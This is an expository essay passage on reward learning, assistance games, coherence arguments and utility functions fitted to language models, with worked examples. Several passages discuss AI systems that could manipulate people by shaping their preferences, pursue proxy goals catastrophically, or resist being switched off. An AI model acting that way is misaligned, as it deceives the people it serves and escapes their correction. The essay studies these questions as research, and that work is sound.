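*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what different kinds of evidence would each leave unknown about the reward function, even in unlimited quantities. The table gives the main results for a single environment. It omits the rewards for steps that can never happen, which no evidence of these kinds can determine.

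| Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | shaping, scale, how an action's reward depends on its result, and how bad rejected actions are |
| Behaviour with errors that follow the formula | shaping, and how an action's reward depends on its result |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete courses of events | scale, and shaping that changes every total by the same amount |
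| Comparisons of partial courses of events, with errors that follow the formula | nothing |

The results for lotteries restate, in terms of rewards, the familiar fact that we can choose a utility scale's zero and unit. Comparing partial courses of events can also reveal the effects of shaping. For example, we could ask the scientist whether a pilot would be worth running if the project then stopped. The scientist would say no under the original rewards, because the pilot earns −1, but yes under the shaped rewards, because it earns 4.

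Error-prone comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because the frequency of errors shows how much better one option is, not only which is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends on knowing the exact form of the errors. Real people are unlikely to follow the assumed formula exactly.

Observing behaviour in varied environments can resolve some of the remaining ambiguity. Suppose an experiment succeeds half the time. A scientist who gets a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure expects 5, and so does a scientist with those rewards reversed. They behave alike until a better instrument raises the chance of success to 90%, when the first expects 9 and the second expects 1. An algorithm that had learned from behaviour with the old instrument might have adopted either reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned in one environment may be completely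 wrong in another for every action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two.

A second environment can expose shaping when rewards depend only on the current state and action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers such rewards and shows that shaping remains possible however much data one collects in a single environment. Suppose the scientist moves to a laboratory with broken equipment, where pilots never produce data. If running a pilot earns −1 wherever it leads, the scientist publishes at once. If it earns 4 wherever it leads, the scientist runs useless pilots forever, for a total of 40. Observing both laboratories therefore distinguishes the two reward functions. It would not if rewards could also depend on the next state, because the shaped reward for a failed pilot would then be −1 + 3.6 − 4 = −1.4, and the scientist would publish at once in either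 case.

The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grid worlds that contain the same two types of cell in different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in the first leaves an ambiguity about the reward function that can cause failures in the second, while feedback in the second is enough for both.

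More data also can't correct a wrong model of the situation. A chatbot sees a user's words but not the beliefs and moods behind them, so it has to estimate this hidden state before it can interpret the user's comparisons. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) gives a bound on the error in this kind of reward learning. One part of the bound shrinks as people supply more comparisons, and another depends on how accurate the model of the hidden state is.

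A helper doesn't need to know which reward function is right if the same action is best under all the remaining candidates. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence are enough to compute an optimal policy for the environment the evidence came from. Perfect comparisons of outcomes are an exception because an order of preference doesn't determine which risks are worth taking, as with the scientist's two projects.

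Economists often need to predict behaviour in conditions that have never existed. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark by Gillingham and colleagues. Danish taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world, so past behaviour offered little direct evidence of what buyers would do if taxes were lower. The researchers instead estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could benefit most citizens, increase revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such predictions are only as reliable as the assumptions used to narrow down the preferences.

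### Helping someone whose reward function is unknown

An assistance game models a helper that does not know what the person it helps wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at first. The robot therefore has a reason to learn the function from the human's behaviour.

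Uncertainty also gives the helper a reason to let the person overrule it. Suppose a helper could submit a scientist's manuscript to a journal, and it assigns equal probability to the scientist valuing this at +10 or at −6.

| Helper's choice | Expected value to the scientist |
|---|---|
| Submit without asking | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask a scientist who never makes mistakes | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 |

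If the scientist gives the wrong answer with probability q, asking is worth 5 − 8q, which is better than submitting without asking as long as q is below ⅜. If the helper instead replaces the two possibilities with their average and treats the submission as worth exactly 2, asking is worth only 2(1 − q), so the helper gains nothing by asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. The helper always remains under the supervision of a fully rational person, but if the person makes mistakes, this requires the helper to represent its uncertainty explicitly instead of relying on a single best estimate.

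De Peuter and Kaski designed an assistant for people like the architect, who have a goal but can't state it and may have biases they are unaware of. The assistant suggests an action, and the person decides whether to take it. The assistant assumes that the person first picks an action of their own, then is more likely to switch to the suggestion the better it seems to them by comparison. It starts with probabilities for many possible reward functions and biases, and updates them after each response. It plans its suggestions partly for their immediate benefit and partly for what it will learn from the response.

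The researchers tested it on simulated people with two tasks. In the first, the person plans a day trip by choosing from 100 sights, which differ in topic, location, price and visit length. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias that made them refuse to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, people who had taken at least 18 actions had significantly better trips with the assistant than with any alternative system. A version that could also change the plan itself was ahead from 8 actions onwards, but gave the person less control. The standard assistant also did better than versions that assumed everyone, or no one, had the bias.

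The second task was to manage stocks of three products under uncertain demand, for people who might be too optimistic or pessimistic about sales. The table shows the average discounted reward over 20 runs of 50 steps.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 123.7 |
| Observe the person, infer the reward function, then take over | 165.6 |
| Take over, but hand back control when uncertain | 163.1 |
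| Advice and direct action | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Take over with the true reward function | 187.6 |

A system that only gave advice did nearly as well as one that knew the true reward function could, but the person had to act at every step. For people who wanted to do very little, it worked best for the system to take over immediately, using general assumptions.

In the day-trip task, the assistant inferred the reward function only slightly better than the other systems. De Peuter and Kaski attribute more of its advantage to people being able to ignore bad advice, whereas a bad direct change takes effect. The person's tacit knowledge corrects the assistant's errors without having to be written down. However, the simulated people made decisions using the same model that the assistant used to interpret them, so the results don't show how well it would work if that model were wrong,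 as it probably would be for real architects.

### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer may instead try to specify a goal in advance and let the system pursue it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information the designer would have to supply. They use "reward" for the score of a whole outcome, here called utility. The designer has a true reward function over outcomes but can only give the agent a proxy. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that scores highest on the proxy.

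They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the performance of two kinds of ignorant robot. An untrained robot knows nothing about its environment or the designer's goals, so it falls over and does little harm. A very capable robot with a randomly generated goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal, and almost any such rearrangement would be terrible for people.

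Call the threshold T. Let B be the average true reward from competently pursuing the best proxy that contains no information about the designer's goals, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

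bits of information about the true function. For example, if T is 0.5 and B is 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 4. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits.

The bracket reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to work like a long list of safe outcomes that the agent tries in order until it finds one it can reach. Four million bits would fit on a floppy disk, but Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

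The theorem has several conditions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent finds and carries out the policy that is best according to the proxy.
- The true rewards provide no information about which results the agent can bring about.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution.

The independence condition is the least realistic, because it means that learning that poisoning one city is bad gives no information about poisoning another. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups that share a reward, with independence only between groups. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching the easiest group. If a group is so broad that a capable agent can nearly always reach it, 1/p is close to 1 and most of the difficulty disappears.

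They reply that similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so reaching a group may be no easier than reaching one of its members. This is plausible for groups of nearly identical outcomes, though less so for a group as broad as "nobody dies", which contains outcomes of every degree of difficulty. But that group also contains many outcomes that people would hate, so its members don't all have the same reward. How much a designer must specify therefore depends on how well a few general principles can summarise what people value, which the theorem does not determine.

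Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the untrained robot if the agent pursues it weakly enough. Their theorem on catastrophe doesn't cover agents that keep learning what the designer wants while they act. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant works this way, but it is not known whether the approach can prevent catastrophe in much more capable systems.

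### Preferences that form during questioning

All these methods assume there is something to learn. The social security experiment suggests that asking for a preference can partly create it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite other evidence that people's judgements are unstable. Schuman and Ludwig found that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Slovic and Tversky asked people about Allais's choices and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds, contradicting their earlier view of what was rational.

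A person can change an answer even if their preference was settled. When Savage reversed one of his answers to Allais's problem, he could treat his original answer as a mistake. He may already have had the utility function that he endorsed on reflection, and "unknown" would then describe it well.

The bids are different because the buyers' valuations may be undetermined rather than unknown. Two buyers might be alike except that one has just written down a high number and the other a low one. If careful thought would lead both to the same price, each had an unknown valuation that the number obscured. If each would settle on a price near their own number, neither had a particular valuation before someone asked.

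*Arbitrarily coherent preferences*, by Ariely and colleagues, describes buyers whose bids depend on an arbitrary starting number. Consistency tests may not detect this dependence. A buyer's bids in one session could satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and an observer could fit a utility function to them that predicted the buyer's other choices that day. If the starting number had been different, the observer might have found a different function that worked equally well.

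Preferences can also be settled in some respects and open in others. Both buyers would rather pay less for the same bottle of wine, and neither would pay a year's salary for it. The set of utility functions used earlier for incomplete preferences can describe this. Every function in the set ranks a lower price above a higher one, but the highest price worth paying varies between functions. Complete knowledge of a buyer's mind would not reduce the set to one function.

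Preferences that change over time raise a separate problem. A student who cares only about malaria may care more about galaxies after a year at an observatory. The student can have a definite utility function at each time, and both functions are then correctly called "unknown". But if the student now ranks the same possible careers in a different order, no single function represents both rankings. A helper that knew both functions would still have to decide which one to maximise, and observing the student more closely would not answer that question.

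These possibilities make it harder to say what good assistance is. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function. This definition only works if people have a reward function before the system intervenes. If questions help to form preferences, an assistant could ask questions that lead people to want whatever is easiest to provide. It would then satisfy their preferences and predict their choices accurately, so measuring either would not reveal its influence.

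## Whether the view says anything if every behaviour fits it

A theory that fits every possible behaviour gives no reason to expect one behaviour rather than another. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that expected utility theory has this problem whenever utility may depend on an agent's whole history, because whatever the agent does then maximises some utility function.

### A utility function for any policy

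Take any policy that never acts at random, and score histories as follows:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy is certain to score 1, whatever the rest of the world does, and any chance of departing from it brings the expected score below 1. The policy therefore maximises expected utility.

This function gives a perfect score even to a cook who smells each egg, breaks the rotten ones into the bowl and throws the good ones away. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses a creature called Alex that just twitches on the ground. Alex also scores 1, but this doesn't mean that Alex wants to twitch as much as possible, or would protect itself so that it can twitch tomorrow. If a fall breaks Alex and the twitching stops, that history scores 1 too. If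 a random number generator drives the twitches, we can count its output among Alex's observations, so that each action again follows from the history.

Using rewards for single steps instead of a score for the whole history doesn't necessarily rule out any behaviour. A policy that depends only on the latest observation maximises a Markov reward of 1 for the action it prescribes and 0 for any other.

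Saying that an agent maximises the expected value of some function of histories therefore rules out no policy. Bales describes the prediction that highly capable AI systems will act as expected utility maximisers. If any function of histories can serve as the utility function, this prediction is bound to be true, because the same description fits every system, even one that has crashed. Predicting that highly capable systems will gather resources or resist being switched off requires a further premise about what they prefer.

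The axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still rule out some preferences. They concern how an agent ranks every pair of lotteries, and a single history of choices reveals very little of that ranking. People's answers to both of Allais's questions reveal more, because the questions involve the same three prizes, and no utilities for those prizes make both of the usual answers maximise expected utility.

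### Redescribing the outcomes

Allais's choices stop violating independence if the outcomes are described in more detail. Someone who turns down a guaranteed $1 million and then wins nothing may feel regret, so winning nothing under option 2 could be worse than winning nothing under option 4. Suppose the utility is 0 for winning nothing, −2 for winning nothing and regretting it, 1 for winning $1 million and 1.2 for winning $5 million. Option 1 is then worth 1, and option 2 is worth 0.01 × (−2) + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 = 0.99. Option 3 is worth 0.11 and option 4 is worth 0.12. These utilities therefore fit choosing option 1 over option 2 and option 4 over option 3.

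The economist Amartya Sen described a simpler case in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest who would like an apple politely takes nothing if only one is left in the basket, but takes one if there are two. The guest's preference between an apple and nothing seems to reverse when a second apple is added. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing what they are trying to do.

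A defender of the theory can split "an apple" into "the last apple" and "an apple that leaves another". The guest's behaviour then fits utilities of 0 for the last apple, 1 for nothing and 2 for an apple that leaves another. But no basket offers both kinds of apple, so the guest can never choose between them. If every outcome includes a record of the options the agent turned down, no outcome appears in two sets of options, and no two choices can conflict.

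We can redescribe moral duties in the same way. Suppose a person refuses to break a promise even when this would stop two strangers from breaking theirs. If we describe outcomes only by how many promises are broken, the person has chosen two broken promises over one. If we also include who broke them, we can subtract 10 for the person's own broken promise and 1 for each stranger's, and refusing is best. With eleven strangers, breaking the promise would be best, so an absolute duty needs an infinite penalty or a list of utilities compared in order.

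The philosopher John Broome looked for a principled limit on redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But Maurice prefers climbing to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains would be cowardly. He can avoid a cycle by treating staying at home after turning down the mountains as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome allows this only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

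Sen's guest passes this test because taking the last apple leaves none for anyone else. A guest who takes an apple only if the basket holds an even number fails it, unless there is some reason to care about even numbers.

Under Broome's rule, the axioms again rule out some behaviour, but applying the rule requires a view about which differences are worth caring about, which the theory was supposed to leave open. Someone who only wants to describe behaviour can instead fix the descriptions of the outcomes before observing any choices. The theory's predictions can then be false, though a false prediction may only mean that the descriptions left out something the agent cares about.

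### Restricting the function

One could also let utility depend only on the state of the world at each moment. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole journeys, a preference for round trips could explain this behaviour. But if each city has a fixed value per day and the traveller can stay anywhere for free, they would do better to go to the city with the highest value and stay there, which would save at least one fare.

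Ngo objects that this restriction excludes reasonable goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether this has happened, because records can be lost or falsified. The restriction is also hard to apply, because the traveller never returns to exactly the same state: they are older, perhaps sunburnt, and remember the trip. To count both stays in San Francisco as the same state, we have to assume that these differences don't matter, and the axioms don't include that assumption.

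How an agent came about may determine which differences matter. If developers score a delivery robot only on parcels delivered and fuel used, a robot that drives in circles gets low scores, and training will tend to remove the habit. The training, rather than the axioms, gives us reason to expect the robot's behaviour to fit a function of parcels and fuel.

Another reply is to allow any utility function, but say that an agent has a goal only if treating it as maximising that function makes it easier to predict than describing its mechanism would. A chess program passes this test, because it is usually easier to predict its moves by asking which would help it win than by working through its code by hand. A robot that only twitches fails it, because "it will twitch again" predicts its behaviour as well as a model of the whole world plus a utility function, and is much shorter.

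The easiest way to think about a system depends on who is predicting it. People who know little about computers may find it easiest to think of a laptop as wanting things. Description length is a more objective test, but it doesn't exclude much. Anyone with a program that reproduces an agent's behaviour can turn it into the trivial utility function by adding a few lines that check whether each action matches the program's output. The trivial function is therefore never much longer than the shortest description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with absurd explanations of people's choices.

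A better test is to fit a function to some of an agent's choices and see whether it predicts the others. The trivial function fails because we can't work out which action scores 1 without already knowing what the agent will do.

### Preferences inside the agent

These replies all treat utility as a summary of behaviour. On this as-if reading, nothing inside the agent has to correspond to the function. On a causal reading, the agent contains something that works like a utility function, such as a stored estimate of how good each option is, and changing it would change what the agent does. The representation theorems support only the as-if reading. The causal reading could be false of an agent even if a simple function predicted all its choices.

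Grace argues that an agent's consistency depends on the preferences and beliefs it has, not on whether an observer can find a function that fits its behaviour. In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes.

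The program may behave as it does because it likes agreeing to offers. It may instead have separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weigh them differently in each comparison. Only in the second case does it have a reason to change its behaviour. Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same, but the second couple is more likely to drive off eventually.

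Grace also argues that a theory can be informative even if it rules out no behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviours more likely than others. Suppose an agent treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably settle on a single value, such as twelve. It is much less likely to come to want one exact sequence of trades, although that would be just as consistent.

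In the discussion of Grace's essay on LessWrong, Shah accepted this reasoning for agents that already care about something. He objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to caring about anything. Ngo objected that nobody can yet define an internal preference without referring to behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. The game's rules define health points exactly, and one can prove theorems about them. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but trying to design an artificial liver to maximise health points would not help anyone understand livers.

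Ngo is right that we can't tell from the theorems what to look for inside an agent, but experiments may still find it. If researchers find a quantity inside an agent that predicts its choices, they can alter the quantity and see whether the choices change.

### A test that choices can fail

The economist Sydney Afriat found a way to test the as-if claim against what people buy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea from Paul Samuelson's work in 1938 to Afriat's theorem of 1967.

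Suppose a laboratory manager has a daily budget of 4 for two goods. The bundle (0, 2) contains none of the first good and two units of the second.

| | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Tuesday | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |

No utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits both purchases:

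1. On Monday, the manager could have bought (2, 1) for 4. This bundle is better than (2, 0), because it contains an extra unit of the second good. The manager chose (0, 2) instead, so u(0, 2) ≥ u(2, 1) > u(2, 0).
2. On Tuesday, the manager could have bought (1, 2) for 4, which is better than (0, 2). The manager chose (2, 0) instead, so u(2, 0) ≥ u(1, 2) > u(0, 2).
3. Each bundle would therefore have to be better than the other.

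The argument works only if the utility function must score more as better and cannot change from day to day. Without the first restriction, a function that gave every bundle the same score would fit any choices. The manager might also want the second good on Mondays and the first on Tuesdays if utility could depend on the day.

For longer lists of purchases, economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A bundle x is directly revealed preferred to y if the agent bought x when y cost no more. More generally, x is revealed preferred to y if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x cost at least as much as y when the agent bought y. Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some increasing utility function fits it.

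A good test needs budgets that cross, so that each allows some bundles the other does not. If prices stay the same and only the budget grows, any two purchases that use up their budgets will pass.

Almost every detailed record of one person's choices contains some violations, according to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), so economists also measure how serious they are. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, the largest fraction of every budget that one can keep while removing all the violations. The manager's index is 0.5, because when each budget counts as 2 instead of 4, the rejected bundle uses all of it and nothing better than that bundle fits. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) interprets a score of 0.95 as behaving as if one had thrown away 5% of the budget.

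The index can miss violations. Suppose the manager buys (2, 0) at prices (1, 1) with a budget of 2, and (0, 2) at prices (1, 2) with a budget of 4. The first purchase means that (2, 0) is at least as good as (0, 2), and the second means that (2, 0) is worse. Buying (0, 2) on the first occasion would have taken the entire budget, so even the slightest reduction in the budget removes the conflict, and the score is 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that this can happen whenever a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one.

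### Consistency in Dutch households

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues used Afriat's test to study how consistency varies between people. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant completed 25 rounds online, dividing points between two accounts at an exchange rate that varied at random. Each account had an equal chance of being the one that paid out. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the participant €0.25 for each point in that round's winning account.

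Scores varied widely. On average, people with higher incomes or more education were more consistent, as were younger people. Among those mainly responsible for their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and the make-up of the household. Adding controls related to people's preferences, information and beliefs hardly changed the link.

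This correlation could not have appeared if every behaviour passed the test. Choi and colleagues conclude that consistency in the experiment reflects a general ability to make good decisions. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because people who are careful with money may also be careful with online surveys.

High consistency doesn't guarantee good choices either. A participant who puts every point in the first account gets a perfect score, because these choices maximise the number of points in that account. But if a line runs from 50 points in the first account to 100 in the second, this participant accepts an even chance of 50 points when an even chance of 100 is available. *Ever since Ellsberg* describes stricter versions of the index that require people to avoid such choices, or to satisfy expected utility theory as a whole.

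Low scores are also hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues list several possible causes, including mistakes in carrying out a choice, simple rules people use to avoid difficult calculations, and preferences that depend on something that changes during the experiment. In the last case, a utility function may exist but depend on more than the amounts in the two accounts.

### Utilities fitted to language models

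In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for utility functions in the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked the models which of two states they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, with the options in reverse order half the time.

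The researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

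The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The researchers used answers about 8,965 pairs to fit a mean and a variance for each outcome, or 1,000 numbers, and tested the result on other pairs. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the majority answers for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The fit was generally better for larger models, and in the largest, less than 1% of sampled triples formed cycles. The utilities of lotteries also came closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes as models became more capable.

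A function that predicts new choices this well gives us information about the models that the trivial function could not. But the results depend partly on how the researchers asked. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used the same countries, but with a rating scale instead of a forced choice. The countries received much more similar scores when the scale had a neutral midpoint, while a scale without one produced a hierarchy. Researchers who force a choice assume that the model's preferences are complete, and may turn weak or absent preferences into a ranking.

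A model's rankings may also depend on the setting. Mazeika and colleagues found that rankings barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or placed them among programming tasks. However, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that changing a model's deployment context shifts its ranking of countries. A utility function fitted in one context may therefore poorly predict the model's behaviour in another.

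Newer studies of consistency have mixed results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between investment portfolios, and transitivity ranged from 95.7% for a small model to 100% for OpenAI's frontier models. However, all the open-weight models except one favoured whichever option came first, and adding an option to the menu changed the relative odds of choosing the others. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models' estimates of what a person would want, such as how much the person would pay for a flight. All six models gave estimates that were too inconsistent for a single utility function to summarise faithfully.

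Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether inconsistent answers are just noise around one ranking. If they are, and the same kind of noise affects every option, a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The researchers repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. All the models violated this condition, even with the wording and the order of the options fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

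The condition is stricter than the one Mazeika and colleagues assumed, because they let the amount of noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A and B have stable utilities of 2 and 1, while C's varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. A nearly always beats B, B beats C 54% of the time, and A beats C only 58% of the time. These choices violate the condition but don't form a cycle. The choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman do form a cycle, so they satisfy neither condition.

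Chawla and colleagues explain such cycles as a mixture of consistent rankings. A model that follows the rankings A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B equally often will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Allowing more rankings makes any data easier to fit, but mixtures also predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one to almost five across models. Some inconsistency probably comes from ignorance rather than conflicting values, because it also appeared in the questions about populations, which have a correct ranking.

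*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) finds less support for mixtures. It tested models on 12 sets of moral choices, which varied the seriousness of the situations and the order of the options. No model's choices fitted a transitive account in all 12 sets. A single ranking worked best, while an account using several rankings failed in most sets for every model. These results may differ from those of Chawla and colleagues because the two studies used different models and questions, but neither study supports attributing one stable utility function to a model in every situation.

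The claim that a model's utilities cause its choices needs separate evidence. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities of larger models from the models' internal activity as they processed a description of an outcome. This suggests that the models represent the utilities, but not that they use them to choose. The largest models also gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

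In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether these utilities motivate models to work harder. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

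| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. The fitted utilities therefore predict what the models choose, but not how hard they work to bring it about. The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed, although the effect of harmful outcomes shows that they did not ignore the stakes.

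### A standard without a procedure

Even an agent with a simple, known utility function may be unable to maximise it. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that the theory requires agents to know their options, work out the consequences and compare them all, and that real people and organisations lack the information and computing power to do this. The theory defines the best choice without providing a procedure for finding it.

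Suppose a scientist has to run 20 experiments, and the time needed to reset the equipment depends on which experiment follows which. The utility function is easy to state, since less time is better. But there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 77 years to check them all. Better methods can handle 20 experiments, but no known method is fast for every problem of this kind as the number of experiments grows.

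Simon proposed that people look for an option that is good enough, a strategy he later called satisficing. The scientist might aim for a schedule of at most 60 days and take the first one that meets this target. If none turns up after an hour, the scientist relaxes the target to 70 days. The scientist makes the target stricter if good schedules are easy to find. The scientist can follow this rule without knowing the best schedule.

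The scientist could reject a 65-day schedule at ten o'clock and accept the same one at noon. A utility function can explain both decisions if it counts the time spent searching as a loss, though an observer who ignores that time might call them inconsistent. Under such a function, the scientist should stop when further search is no longer worth the time. But finding the best moment to stop requires estimating which schedules remain and how long it would take to find them. This can be harder than the original problem, and it also takes time.

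A designer could do this work in advance by testing many simple rules and giving the agent the one with the highest expected utility, so that the agent only has to follow it. But the designer needs to know roughly which problems the agent will face and how often. This is realistic for scheduling experiments in a busy laboratory, but much less so for choosing what to investigate in a new field.

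## Scientific research as utility maximisation

### Dividing effort between studies

Charles Sanders Peirce, a philosopher who also made measurements for the United States Coast Survey, treated the choice of what to investigate as a maximisation problem. In his 1879 *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*, he asked how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a fixed amount of money, time and energy. Wible (1994) argues in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* that the note may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

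Peirce's solution is to divide the effort so that the last unit spent on each study yields the same benefit. If an extra hour would yield more on one study than on another, moving an hour from the second to the first raises the total benefit. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) notes that economists would now call this benefit marginal utility.

Peirce measured a study's progress by how much it reduces the error in a result. Suppose a scientist is measuring two quantities and cares equally about the error in each. A single observation of either has an error of 8 units, and the error falls with the square root of the number of observations. After 16 observations of the first quantity and 64 of the second, the errors are 2 and 1. One more observation would reduce the first error by about 0.06 and the second by about 0.008. The scientist should therefore observe only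 the first quantity until it also has 64 observations, and then divide the effort equally.

Peirce called a study's benefit per unit of cost its "economic urgency". In his formula, doubling the value of an answer doubles the urgency, and doubling the cost of an observation halves it. Doubling the error makes the study 8 to 16 times as urgent. Uncertainty about a question therefore affects urgency more than the value or cost of the answer does. Peirce used the theory to work out how long to swing a pendulum from each of its two ends.

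Returns diminish because each further improvement takes more resources and is worth less. Peirce's example is the chemist William Wollaston, who made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand later chemists with elaborate equipment could not match them. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who revived Peirce's theory in the 1970s, proposed that the number of important findings grows as the square root of the total. By that rule, a field with 10,000 findings has 100 important ones, and needs 40,000 to have 200.

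In a later passage, *§23. Economy of Research*, Peirce grants that knowledge has a value for science that is in one sense absolute. But time, energy and equipment cost money, and someone has to divide them among studies. Even purely scientific knowledge therefore has a relative money value, the amount it is worth spending to get it. One study's value also depends on the others, because having one kind of knowledge makes any substitute for it less worth pursuing.

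### What a test is worth

Before choosing a project, a scientist can often gather evidence about whether it will work. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing.

The scientist with two projects has utilities, derived from choices between gambles, of 1 for a full explanation, 0.7 for a partial one and 0 for no result. Without further evidence, the scientist chooses the safe project, worth 0.7, over the risky one, which has a 60% chance of a full explanation.

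Suppose a test could reveal whether the risky project will succeed. The scientist would choose the risky project if the test predicted success, which has a probability of 60%, and the safe one otherwise. The expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, compared with 0.7 without the test, so the test is worth 0.18.

Now suppose that the test is right only 80% of the time, whether or not the project would succeed.

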